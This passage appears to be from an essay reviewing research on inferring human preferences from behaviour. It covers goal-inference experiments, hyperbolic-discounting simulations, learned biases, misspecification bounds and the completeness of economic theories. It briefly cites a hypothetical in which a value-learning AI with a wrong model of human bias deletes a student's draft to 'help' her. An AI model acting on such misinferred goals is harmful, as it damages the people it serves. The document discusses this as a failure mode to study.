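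An earlier pilot in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found a larger gap. Eight people judged ten paths through the maze of doors and keys, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. A model of limited planning had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann formula. The limited-planning model was also tested on paths made by five people playing the agent. After seeing three quarters of each path, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. Guessing would have given 33% and 20%.

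These samples are small, and the tasks are puzzles with a short list of possible goals, but other studies have found similar results. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* summarises studies in which such models closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people watched someone build with blocks and judged either the builder's goal or which action had produced a given result. A planning model again matched their judgements better than rules of thumb did.

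### An instinct that an AI may lack

The participants in these experiments assume that an agent who locks a gem out of reach has failed, and never seriously consider that it wanted to fail. The agent's behaviour can't establish this, so the participants are supplying the sort of normative assumption that a value learner needs.

Armstrong thinks people make such assumptions by instinct. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett adopts the intentional stance to predict what someone will do. Armstrong's "preference stance" has the same ingredients, but its purpose is to find out what someone wants in order to give it to them. His theorem with Mindermann implies that a model can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

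In everyday life, predicting people and understanding what they want seem to go together, since we predict a friend better once we know what she wants. Armstrong attributes this to an evolved ability to model others as beings like ourselves, which he calls the empathy machine. Our goals, our ideas about our goals and our expectations of other people all evolved together, so we can easily infer one from another. People also applied this ability to the weather and explained it by gods. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder because we can already model anger, but to anyone without that ability it is much more complicated than electromagnetism.

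Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI could have every video feed, all of social science and perfect predictions of human behaviour, and still decide that people are fully rational and want whatever they get. In his view, "It would not be wrong." Designers would have to build something like the empathy machine into the AI so that it divides behaviour into preferences and mistakes the way people do.

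A reader called Veedrac, whose comment had prompted the post, thought that Armstrong was confusing preferences with the numbers used to represent them. A temperature scale can run up or down, and we can't use simplicity to decide which is right, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac argued that people likewise really do like some things more than others, because liking is an emotional state that they are in. Armstrong's proof is about mathematical functions, and Veedrac doubted that it applies to physical people, who are not arbitrary programs. Veedrac also argued that Thor would become the best explanation as soon as someone saw him in the sky throwing spears of lightning.

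Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific preferences, but that this didn't bother him because people can define their preferences well enough through their own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac asked whether the same would be true of an observer who understood feelings completely. This seems to be their main disagreement. The theorem covers an observer who has only a person's policy, so it doesn't rule out that feelings would show which outcomes the person prefers and which they want to avoid. But the observer would need to know which brain states are pleasant, and to accept that pleasant feelings are what matters.

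The goal-inference experiments make Armstrong's task look a little easier. The models that imitate people's judgements have only a few adjustable numbers, such as the noise in an agent's actions and how far ahead it thinks. A designer could write these models into an AI, at least for problems where the possible goals are listed in advance, though the AI would have no such list outside the laboratory. Zhi-Xuan and Mann's team acknowledge that the goals people pursue are easily infinite in number, and that their model leaves out the way some goals serve others.

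An AI that could predict people perfectly would also predict how they interpret each other. It would predict, for example, that anyone watching the agent in the maze would say the agent wanted the red gem. So it might not need an empathy machine of its own to learn how people divide behaviour into preferences and mistakes. It would need an instruction to treat those judgements as the standard, which is another normative assumption, but a fairly short one.

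### Where people's readings differ

An instruction to follow human judgement works only as far as human judgements agree. The correlations above compare models with the participants' average judgements, so they don't show how much individuals differed.

Small changes in the task can shift the averages too. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues told the volunteers that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. The best-fitting $\beta$ fell from 2.0 to 0.5, so the volunteers seemed to assume much more erratic aliens. The best-fitting chance of a change of goal after each move rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues think the wording may have caused the difference, or that looking back is harder.

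*What Are They Up To?* found that observers judge intentions by combining their prior expectations with the movement they see, and that the balance depends on the type of intention. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people watched someone share food in a risky way. When they were unsure about both the relationship and the surroundings, they inferred that the two people were closer and also that a safer way of sharing would have taken more effort. A model with no concept of relationships couldn't make the first inference. Two observers with different beliefs about how close the pair were could therefore interpret the same act differently, even if both reasoned well.

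People disagree more when they watch something unfamiliar. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched robots learn two tasks and described what they thought was going on. Some thought the robot was trying to complete the task, others thought it was trying to get better at it, and some said it had no goals.

Observers can also agree about a goal without agreeing about what went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two animations they saw. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but people identified slips of action correctly only 20% of the time. Recognising the goal was enough for these puzzles, but an assistant deciding whether to steady someone's hand or explain the rules would also need to know what kind of mistake the person had made.

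None of these experiments asked the agent whether it accepted the observers' interpretation, and a real person might not. The woman's friends may all agree that her late-night biscuits are a bad habit, but she regards them as the best part of her day. Relying on people's shared way of reading each other would support her friends' interpretation, while using Steiner's meta-preferences would give at least some weight to hers.

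## Computer experiments with simulated people whose preferences are known

When a program infers a real person's preferences, researchers can't look up that person's reward function to check the answer. They can instead test the program on a simulated person, which is a second program that makes choices. The researchers give the simulated person a reward function and some flaw in how it pursues that reward. The first program, called the observer, is given the choices but not the reward function. The researchers then compare the rewards it infers with the ones they wrote.

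Suppose a simulated version of the woman with the strawberries values a strawberry at 2 and a biscuit at 1, but always takes whichever is nearer when she is tired. If the biscuit is usually nearer, an observer whose model omits this flaw may infer that she prefers biscuits. The researcher can score the mistake by letting an assistant act on the inferred rewards. An assistant that always gave her biscuits would score 50%, because she values a biscuit half as much as a strawberry. The researcher can also vary the size of the flaw and see how quickly the score changes.

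### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulated people walking across a grid to find lunch. The simulated people's flaw was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away shrinks to $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone with an ordinary discount factor never reverses a preference like this, because each extra day of waiting reduces the reward's value by the same proportion.

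One of the simulated people, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café and ends up in a donut shop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donut is worth 3 when she eats it and −1 a step later, while lunch at the café is worth 1 at first and 3 a step later. She starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the café. With $k = 1$, the donut is worth 0.55 to her at the start and the café 0.60, so she heads for the café. Her route passes the donut shop, and at its door the donut is worth 2.50 and the café, two steps further on, only 1.08, so she goes in.

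Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Another simulated person, Beth, has similar tastes but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their observer uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise fit a path. Alice's path suggests that she either chooses very erratically or is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the donut shop. If she liked the café much more, she would have walked past the donuts. Beth's detour is harder to interpret if a noodle shop in that direction is closed, because she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

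In another test, the same person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. That is only slightly above even odds, which seems about right for three choices. An observer that didn't allow for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the paths that Alice and Beth took, the participants also favoured explanations involving temptation.

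### Nine days of putting off a paper

Steinhardt and Evans use the same flaw in an example about procrastination. A person, again called Alice, has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of −1 for her, and relaxing has a utility of 0. If she does the work, she later receives a reward $R$, less a tiny amount for each day of delay. The observer knows the utility of working and has to infer $R$ from whether she works or relaxes each day.

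A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes it on the ninth. One observer assumes that she is rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she has relaxed for six days, it assigns a very high probability to $R$ being less than 1, which would mean the paper isn't worth the work to her. When she writes it, the observer's average estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it started. Its best explanation of all nine days is that her choices are mostly noise, which leaves it with almost no information about what she wants.

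The other observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting, so it can represent someone who always means to start tomorrow, and it never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Suppose that finishing the paper is worth 2.5 to her, that the reward comes a day after the work, and that $k = 1$. Working today is then worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$, and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 \approx 0.33$. She therefore prefers to wait every day until the ninth, when her only options are working, worth 0.25, and not working, worth 0.

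A simplified calculation with invented probabilities shows how the two observers' conclusions diverge. The stricter observer starts by giving a 40% probability to an Alice who cares about the paper and is nearly rational, 40% to one who doesn't care and is nearly rational, and 20% to one who behaves at random and is equally likely to care or not. On any given day, these three would work with probabilities of 90%, 0.01% and 50% respectively. The more flexible observer splits the first 40% equally between the nearly rational Alice who cares and a procrastinator who cares. The procrastinator works with a probability of 5% on each of the first eight days and 95% on the last. The table gives each observer's probability that Alice cares about the paper.

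| What Alice has done | Stricter observer | Observer that allows procrastination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Relaxed for 1 day | 17% | 37% |
| Relaxed for 3 days | 3% | 31% |
| Relaxed for 6 days | 0.4% | 27% |
| Relaxed for 8 days | 0.1% | 25% |
| Written the paper on day 9 | 45% | 99.8% |

An assistant that used the stricter observer might cancel Alice's reminders on day 6. Steinhardt and Evans specify her choices but no true $R$, so their example shows how much the assumed planner matters but doesn't prove either observer right.

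Hyperbolic discounting may also be the wrong flaw to assume. Chebolu and Dayan classify several types of procrastination with different possible causes, and simulate when people would complete tasks under three kinds of model. In one of these, people wait because a more interesting task may come along. If Alice were waiting for that reason, an observer that attributed her delay to impatience could misjudge how much she valued the paper.

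Assuming the wrong flaw in someone's decision-making can be worse than assuming none. Rohin Shah and three co-authors imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and misses it because she expected the work to take only two weeks. An observer that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI trying to help might then delete her draft so that she can write it again. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) simulates people whose flawed decisions come from the interaction between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong goals for these people and recommend interventions that leave them worse off. An adapted version infers the right goals, but it has the two-system structure built in.

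### Accurate predictions from the wrong goal

Choosing whichever planner predicts best might not avoid these mistakes. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does boring tasks for 99 days and reaches her goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys the tasks is wrong only on day 100. A model that correctly includes her goal could be right every day, but if it has her daily routine slightly wrong and mispredicts two days, it will look worse.

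Scoring the models on their confidence as well as their accuracy doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each model gets a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when something happens that it gave a probability of $p$. The wrong model gives the boring task 99% every day, so its penalty is very small for 99 days and 6.6 bits on the last, when she does something else, for a total of 8.1 bits. A model with the right goal that gives 90% to what she does each day gets a total of 15.2 bits. It would need to give about 94.6% to match the wrong model.

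In real life, the details of what she does might reveal her plan. Someone studying for an exam tends to study the chapters that will be on it, and an observer who knows about the exam can predict this. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but they point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree-like structure, so researchers expected models that represented the trees to be better at predicting the next word. Simpler models that treated text as a sequence did better, because the trees mattered mainly in unusual sentences, and getting those right hardly affected the average score. Understanding people's long-term plans could likewise do little to improve the average accuracy of predictions about their behaviour.

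The wrong model fails if a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will carry on with the boring task. A researcher could therefore test models in new situations or, as Steinhardt and Evans suggest, give extra weight to the predictions that depend most on what she wants, though someone would have to decide which predictions those are.

### Learning the flaw instead of assuming it

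Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could work out a person's biases from data without a list to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for fairly weak ones.

All their methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. With only this assumption, an observer could still reverse all the rewards and conclude that a competent person is trying to get the worst possible result. To rule this out, one method assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns from those tasks how the person plans, then infers the rewards in the others. Another method is given none of the rewards and assumes that the person is close to rational. It starts with a rational planner, then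 adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Each task took place on a randomly generated 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. At each step, the simulated person could move in one of four directions or stay put, though moves sometimes went sideways instead. Of the six kinds of person, one planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically like Alice and Beth, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged risk. Of those last two, one overestimated how often moves would go as intended, and the other underestimated it. Each kind had a version with Boltzmann noise and a version without, making 12 simulated people in all.

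For each of them, the observer had 8,000 records of behaviour. In the method with some known rewards, 7,000 of these included the rewards. The observer represented the person's planner with a neural network whose structure resembles the steps of an ordinary planning calculation. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate a perfectly rational planner or a Boltzmann-rational one and then kept it fixed.

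The table gives averages over the 12 people. "Reward earned" is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. "Actions predicted" is how often the observer correctly predicted the person's next action on new grids, which had the same rewards but different walls.

| How the observer models planning | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
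| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Starts from a rational planner and adjusts it | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 69% |

The observer in the last row predicted actions best but was almost useless for learning what people wanted. Nothing required its planner to behave sensibly, so the network could fit the actions with rewards that had little to do with the true ones. It also predicted well on new grids, so it had not simply memorised the data. This is much stronger evidence than the 99-day example that better prediction need not bring better knowledge of preferences, although it comes from one kind of network on one kind of puzzle.

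Both methods that learned the flaw from a sensible starting point did better on average than the two fixed assumptions. The gain over the better fixed assumption was largest for the noisy discounter who foresees temptation, where the method with known rewards earned 98.8% and the Boltzmann assumption 74.5%. But for the noisy person who overestimated how often moves would go as intended, the Boltzmann assumption earned 84.1% and the method with known rewards 79.2%.

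The neural network introduced errors of its own. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an observer that used an exact planning calculation earned 98.1%, while the learning methods earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the flaw. This holds for all six people without noise, but the exact calculation earned only about 9% with two of the noisy people, and its average over all 12 was 71.9%, below both learning methods. Their broader recommendation to combine existing knowledge of human biases with flexible learning fits the results better than choosing either approach alone.

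Later work has tried giving the observer a more realistic kind of flaw to look for. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas let the observer infer both a person's goals and how much computation the person does before acting. Someone who stops thinking early makes different mistakes from someone whose hand slips at random, and the observer can use the difference to tell them apart.

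### How accurate the model of a person has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a better but still imperfect model of human error guarantees better inferred rewards. They found that it does not in the worst case, but does under some extra conditions.

An example adapted from theirs shows how a small error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the woman sprinkles sugar on her strawberries, using any amount from 0 to 1, and the observer wants to know whether she likes a little or a lot. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees her use the full amount once, so it infers that she likes a lot. In fact she likes very little, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an amount within a trillionth of the one the observer happened to see. This quirk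 affects only about one choice in a thousand, so the model still describes her behaviour almost perfectly.

Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this can be constructed for any record of behaviour, in any task where actions vary continuously. The model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour in every situation, and each recorded action can be the one the person was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred rewards can still be more than half the largest possible. But constructing the quirk requires knowing the record first and placing the quirk exactly on the recorded actions. There is no reason to expect human biases to line up with the recorded actions this way, so Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely in practice.

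For the good news, they measure how far the observer's model is from the person's real behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra surprise that the model's predictions cause on average compared with perfect predictions. Write $\theta^*$ for the numbers that describe the person's true rewards and $\tilde\theta$ for the ones that the observer infers. If $D$ is the average divergence when the model has the true rewards, their bound is

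$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the observer moves away from the best-fitting rewards. Suppose data are unlimited. With the true rewards, the model's average surprise is $D$ above the minimum. The best-fitting rewards can't bring it below the minimum, so they improve on the true ones by at most $D$. If the two sets of rewards are a distance $x$ apart, the improvement is at least $cx^2/2$, so $cx^2/2$ can be no more than $D$.

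Suppose the simulated woman takes the strawberry 90% of the time because it is worth 2.20 more to her than the biscuit, with $\beta = 1$. The observer wrongly assumes that she also has a slight habit of taking biscuits, so even if it knew her true tastes, it would expect her to take the strawberry only 88% of the time. Here $D$ is about 0.002 and $c$ is about 0.09 over the relevant range, so by the bound the error can be at most about 0.21. The observer infers a gap of 2.40, an error of 0.20. If researchers halved the assumed habit, the error would roughly halve too.

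The bound needs $c$ to be above zero everywhere. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a small grid where this condition fails. In that grid, going up is the best move when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

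They then tested the relationship on simulated people. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a person could try for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance that a move would go the wrong way. The observer had to infer how much the goal was worth, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some simulated people thought they had more control over their movements than they did, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward was small when the observer's model was nearly right, and rose gradually as the flaw grew.

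The same held in versions of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged their engines and players who had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing a simpler version of the game. These players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate them, then gave the observer a model of the player that mixed this network with a nearly perfect player. The larger the imitation network's share of the mixture, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

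This test favours a good result because the observer's model gets closer and closer to the network that stands in for the human players. Psychologists who improve a theory of human error don't know which changes will bring it closer to the truth, and may correct one part of the theory while leaving a worse mistake elsewhere. It is still encouraging that human mistakes in the game produced no sudden jumps in the error.

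### Why the harsher theorems still hold

Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate showed that even a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred rewards. The apparent contradiction arises because the two results rest on different assumptions about what the observer is unsure of.

In the strawberry-picking example, the woman's behaviour under the wrong discount factor could be explained exactly by picking being either mildly unpleasant or dreadful. An observer can move gradually from one explanation to the other without worsening the fit, so $c$ is zero and the bound is uninformative. Hong and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that only one set of rewards fits best. They call this assumption "rather strong" and regard the ambiguity of rewards as a separate problem. In their experiments,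 the observer had to infer only one number and knew everything else about the rewards, so it could not confuse two explanations in this way.

Skalse and Abate also measure error differently from Hong and colleagues. If the woman very slightly prefers strawberries and the observer infers that she very slightly prefers biscuits, Skalse and Abate's measure counts the preference as completely reversed, while Hong and colleagues' counts it as a tiny error in a number. The second measure is a better guide to how accurately the observer knows that number. But a small error by this measure doesn't guarantee that acting on the number will do little harm, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a small difference in rewards leads to very different results in some environments.

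The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 2, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it limits the divergence to about 8.9, which rules out hardly any errors. The discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.0001 to bring the bound down to 0.08.

A better model of human psychology therefore helps a value learner most once something else has narrowed down what the person might want. An observer that knows the woman is trying to reach a landing pad can learn where it is from her clumsy flying, but it might not be able to work out what she wants if it has to consider every possible reward function.

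### People who are still learning what they like

In most of these simulations, the person's tastes and habits stay fixed, but real people often have to discover what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before realising that she likes thrillers best. The recommender sees which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them. The paper proves what an observer could learn in such cases.

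The first assumption is only that the user's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. The observer can then find her favourite by assuming that she likes best whatever she chose last. The observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most the loss from one bad guess. But the observer can't generally learn how she values the alternatives. A user who watches nothing but thrillers may care only for thrillers, or may enjoy every genre equally. Both descriptions fit everything she does, however long the observer watches, but they lead to different recommendations if the service runs out of thrillers.

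An observer can therefore learn more from someone who sometimes picks the worse option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assume that the user chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates of how good each option is, and that those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer rewards from how often she has chosen each option, ignoring that she was learning.

Her early choices mislead the observer, but they matter less as the record grows. Suppose the woman chooses strawberries and biscuits equally often for 100 afternoons, then takes the strawberry 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the true gap in value is 2.20. After 1,000 afternoons she has taken the strawberry 86% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.82. After 10,000, she has taken it 89.6% of the time, which implies 2.15. Under one plausible rate of learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer's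 average error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data. This bound on the error is much weaker if she hardly ever chooses one of the options.

The observer has to know $\beta$, and the user has to eventually learn what is good for her. Someone who tries olives once as a child, dislikes them and never tries them again may not learn whether she would like them now. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture human limits on reasoning, since the learner would need perfect estimates of every option's value to behave exactly as the formula says. They also leave open whether an observer could do well by some other measures of error.

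### What the answer key assumes

In these experiments, researchers always score the observer's answer against a reward function that they wrote themselves. Whether a real person has such a function is disputed.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker called Bob who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse anyway. They don't think this shows he values smoking, and they would not want an AI to offer him cigarettes at random moments. But the theory that he values it predicts his choices well across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones.

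Two researchers could each build a simulated Bob, one with a reward for smoking and the other with a reward for health and a powerful addiction that overrides it. If they adjusted the numbers carefully, the two Bobs would behave identically in every situation. An observer that saw only their behaviour would have to infer the same preferences for both, so it would pass one researcher's test and fail the other's. The researchers cannot learn from any simulation which program resembles the real Bob.

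Steinhardt and Evans mention that one could decide by treating the choices people make after enough reflection as a sign of their true values. People might think for longer, take advice, or try out the options first. A researcher could simulate this, but would again have to specify in advance that reflection brings the simulated person closer to the programmed reward, and whether it does so in real people is part of what the researcher wanted to know.

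The simulated flaws are also simpler and more consistent than human ones. Shah and colleagues say that people may have systematic failings quite unlike the programmed ones, and may use different rules of thumb in different tasks, which would break an assumption shared by all the methods in their study. Failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than success. If an observer can't recover the preferences of a program with a definite reward and one simple flaw from 8,000 records of its behaviour, it is unlikely to recover a person's. Success shows only that the observer can find a reward function when one exists and the flaw is of a kind it can represent.

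## Experiments that predict real people's choices

Researchers usually test a model of real people by checking whether it predicts their choices. Economists and psychologists have tested both agent models and statistical predictors this way, and their results show how much predictable behaviour the agent models miss. It is less clear whether the most accurate predictors contain anything an AI could treat as a preference.

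### Completeness

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate any model could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be striking for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, but very poor for predicting the movement of Earth. The masses and positions of the sun and planets are enough to predict Earth's movement well, while past prices are only a small part of what affects a share's price.

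They therefore compare a model's improvement over a naive guess with the largest improvement anyone could make from the same information. They call this ratio the model's completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average error on new data. Suppose the woman with the strawberries is offered a plate with a strawberry and a biscuit, and takes the strawberry 90% of the time. For an observer who knows only what is on the plate, the best possible prediction is wrong 10% of the time, while a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time. A model that is wrong 14% of the time is $(50-14)/(50-10)$, or 90%, complete.

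Researchers can estimate the lowest possible error if many people have answered the same questions. Without using any theory of people, they make a lookup table that predicts the average or most common answer to each question, then test it on answers left out of the table.

*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a leading theory in each of three areas. In the table, the errors for games are the share of wrong predictions, and the others are average squared errors.

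| What people did | Naive guess | Theory | Best possible | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a price on lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Played games with no clearly inferior action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Played games that reward cooperation | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Played games with one action that stands out | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Tried to imitate coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

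In the lottery study, 179 students in Zurich stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries, half of which involved losses. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, an agent model in which people value gains and losses differently and treat probabilities as if they were distorted. For a lottery that pays a sum $z$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the predicted price $c$ satisfies $v(c) = w(p)\,v(z)$, where

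$$v(z) = z^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

The parameters $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the data. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which are close to the values that fit the students, the theory predicts a price of about 8 francs for a 10% chance of 50 francs, which has an average payout of 5 francs. It predicts a price of about 34 francs for a 90% chance of 50 francs, which has an average payout of 45 francs.

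In these games, two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. The theory assumes that some players choose at random, while others work out the best reply to the less sophisticated players they expect to meet. It is nearly complete for games in which one action pays much better than the rest against a random opponent, because most people find that action. It does worse when players could get a better result only by cooperating. In one of these games, both players would get 80 if they both chose their second action, but in the theory only players choosing at random ever choose it. Fudenberg and colleagues leave open what the theory is missing, though a wish to cooperate is an obvious candidate.

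In the coin-toss task, people recruited online produced strings of eight heads and tails, and were told they would be paid only if a program couldn't confidently identify the strings as human. The theory predicts the eighth toss from the first seven by assuming that people switch too often. They do, but the theory misses much of the pattern in their choices, since a lookup table that uses only the number of heads so far is 59% complete. Everyone presumably wanted their string to look random, so the regularities the theory misses concern people's abilities rather than their desires.

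The figures therefore differ partly because some theories are better than others and partly because researchers chose different tests. For example, the same theory of games is 68% or 97% complete, depending on which games researchers test it on.

Completeness also depends on the information available for prediction. The lottery table contains no information about who is answering. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the best possible error on other lotteries was 55.45. Prospect theory, with separate parameter values for each group, had an error of 57.14, which made it 96% complete.

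A perfect physical model would have all the relevant information, including the state of each student's brain. If its error were zero, prospect theory's improvement on the naive guess would be about 34% of the achievable improvement, not 92%. So physical detail could still improve prediction even when completeness is high. Some of the remaining error comes from differences between individuals, though, and an agent model can represent many of those by using different parameter values for each person.

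### Could the theory have fitted anything?

As with the beliefs of Dennett's lectern, a theory with adjustable numbers may fit only because someone chose the numbers to fit. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by inventing data. They generate random answers that respect only a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and see how well the theory fits them. A theory's restrictiveness is

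$$r = \text{average of } \frac{\text{error of the theory's best fit}}{\text{error of the naive guess}}$$

over the invented data sets. A restrictiveness of 0 means that the theory can fit anything that obeys the basic rules, while a restrictiveness of 1 means that it never improves on the naive guess.

Cumulative prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.29 on the 25 lotteries with no losses, which means it is on average 71% complete on made-up answers, compared with 95% on real ones. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the theory captures some structure beyond the basic rules, but not much. They also tested versions with fewer adjustable parameters.

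| What the theory can adjust | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both numbers for probability | 95% | 0.29 |
| Both numbers for probability | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value of money and one number for probability | 84% | 0.43 |
| Value of money only | 18% | 0.81 |

The last version is expected utility theory, which assumes that people judge probabilities correctly but that the value of an extra franc can depend on how much they stand to win. It captures less than a fifth of the predictable pattern in people's choices. The version in the second row treats every franc as equally valuable and still captures nearly all of the pattern, because most of it is in how people respond to probabilities.

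This complicates value learning. Suppose a student wouldn't sell a 10% chance of 50 francs for less than 8 francs. She may enjoy having something to hope for, in which case an AI could reasonably buy her a ticket at that price. Or she may misjudge small probabilities, in which case the AI should explain the odds. The curve $w(p)$ predicts her price equally well in both cases, so it is unclear whether the curve, the most useful part of this agent model, belongs to the reward function or to the planner.

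A theory can also be restrictive and predict well. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) used a statistical predictor to find one. They started with a theory in which players choose whatever pays best on average against a random opponent, and trained a set of decision trees to predict play in 86 games. The trees correctly predicted the most common choice in 14 games where the theory failed. In each of these, another action paid almost as well on average as the one the theory predicted, and its payoffs varied less.

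Fudenberg and Liang therefore added a single number for dislike of risk to the theory, and the revised theory predicted at least as well as the trees. Its restrictiveness was 0.91, which means it would fit random data poorly. The trees had no term for disliking risk, but researchers could use them to see where to look for a missing preference.

Counting adjustable parameters is a poor way to judge how flexible a theory is. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites variants of lottery theories whose restrictiveness ranges from 0.28 to 0.92, and even variants with the same number of parameters differ widely. It also considers which parameter values a theory treats as likely before seeing the data. Prospect theory becomes much more restrictive if its users commit to the values found in earlier research. An AI could likewise start from what is known about other people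 and limit how far one person's data can move its parameters.

### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

Small data sets make it hard to tell whether a simple theory is right or just adequate for the few questions asked. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous data set. They paid participants based on one randomly selected gamble.

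The researchers then trained a series of neural networks, starting with one that had to obey expected utility theory. In that network, the probability of choosing gamble $A$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ is its probability and $u$ is a curve that the network learns. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The curve that the network found looked much like the ones economists had proposed, with each extra gain worth a little less than the one before.

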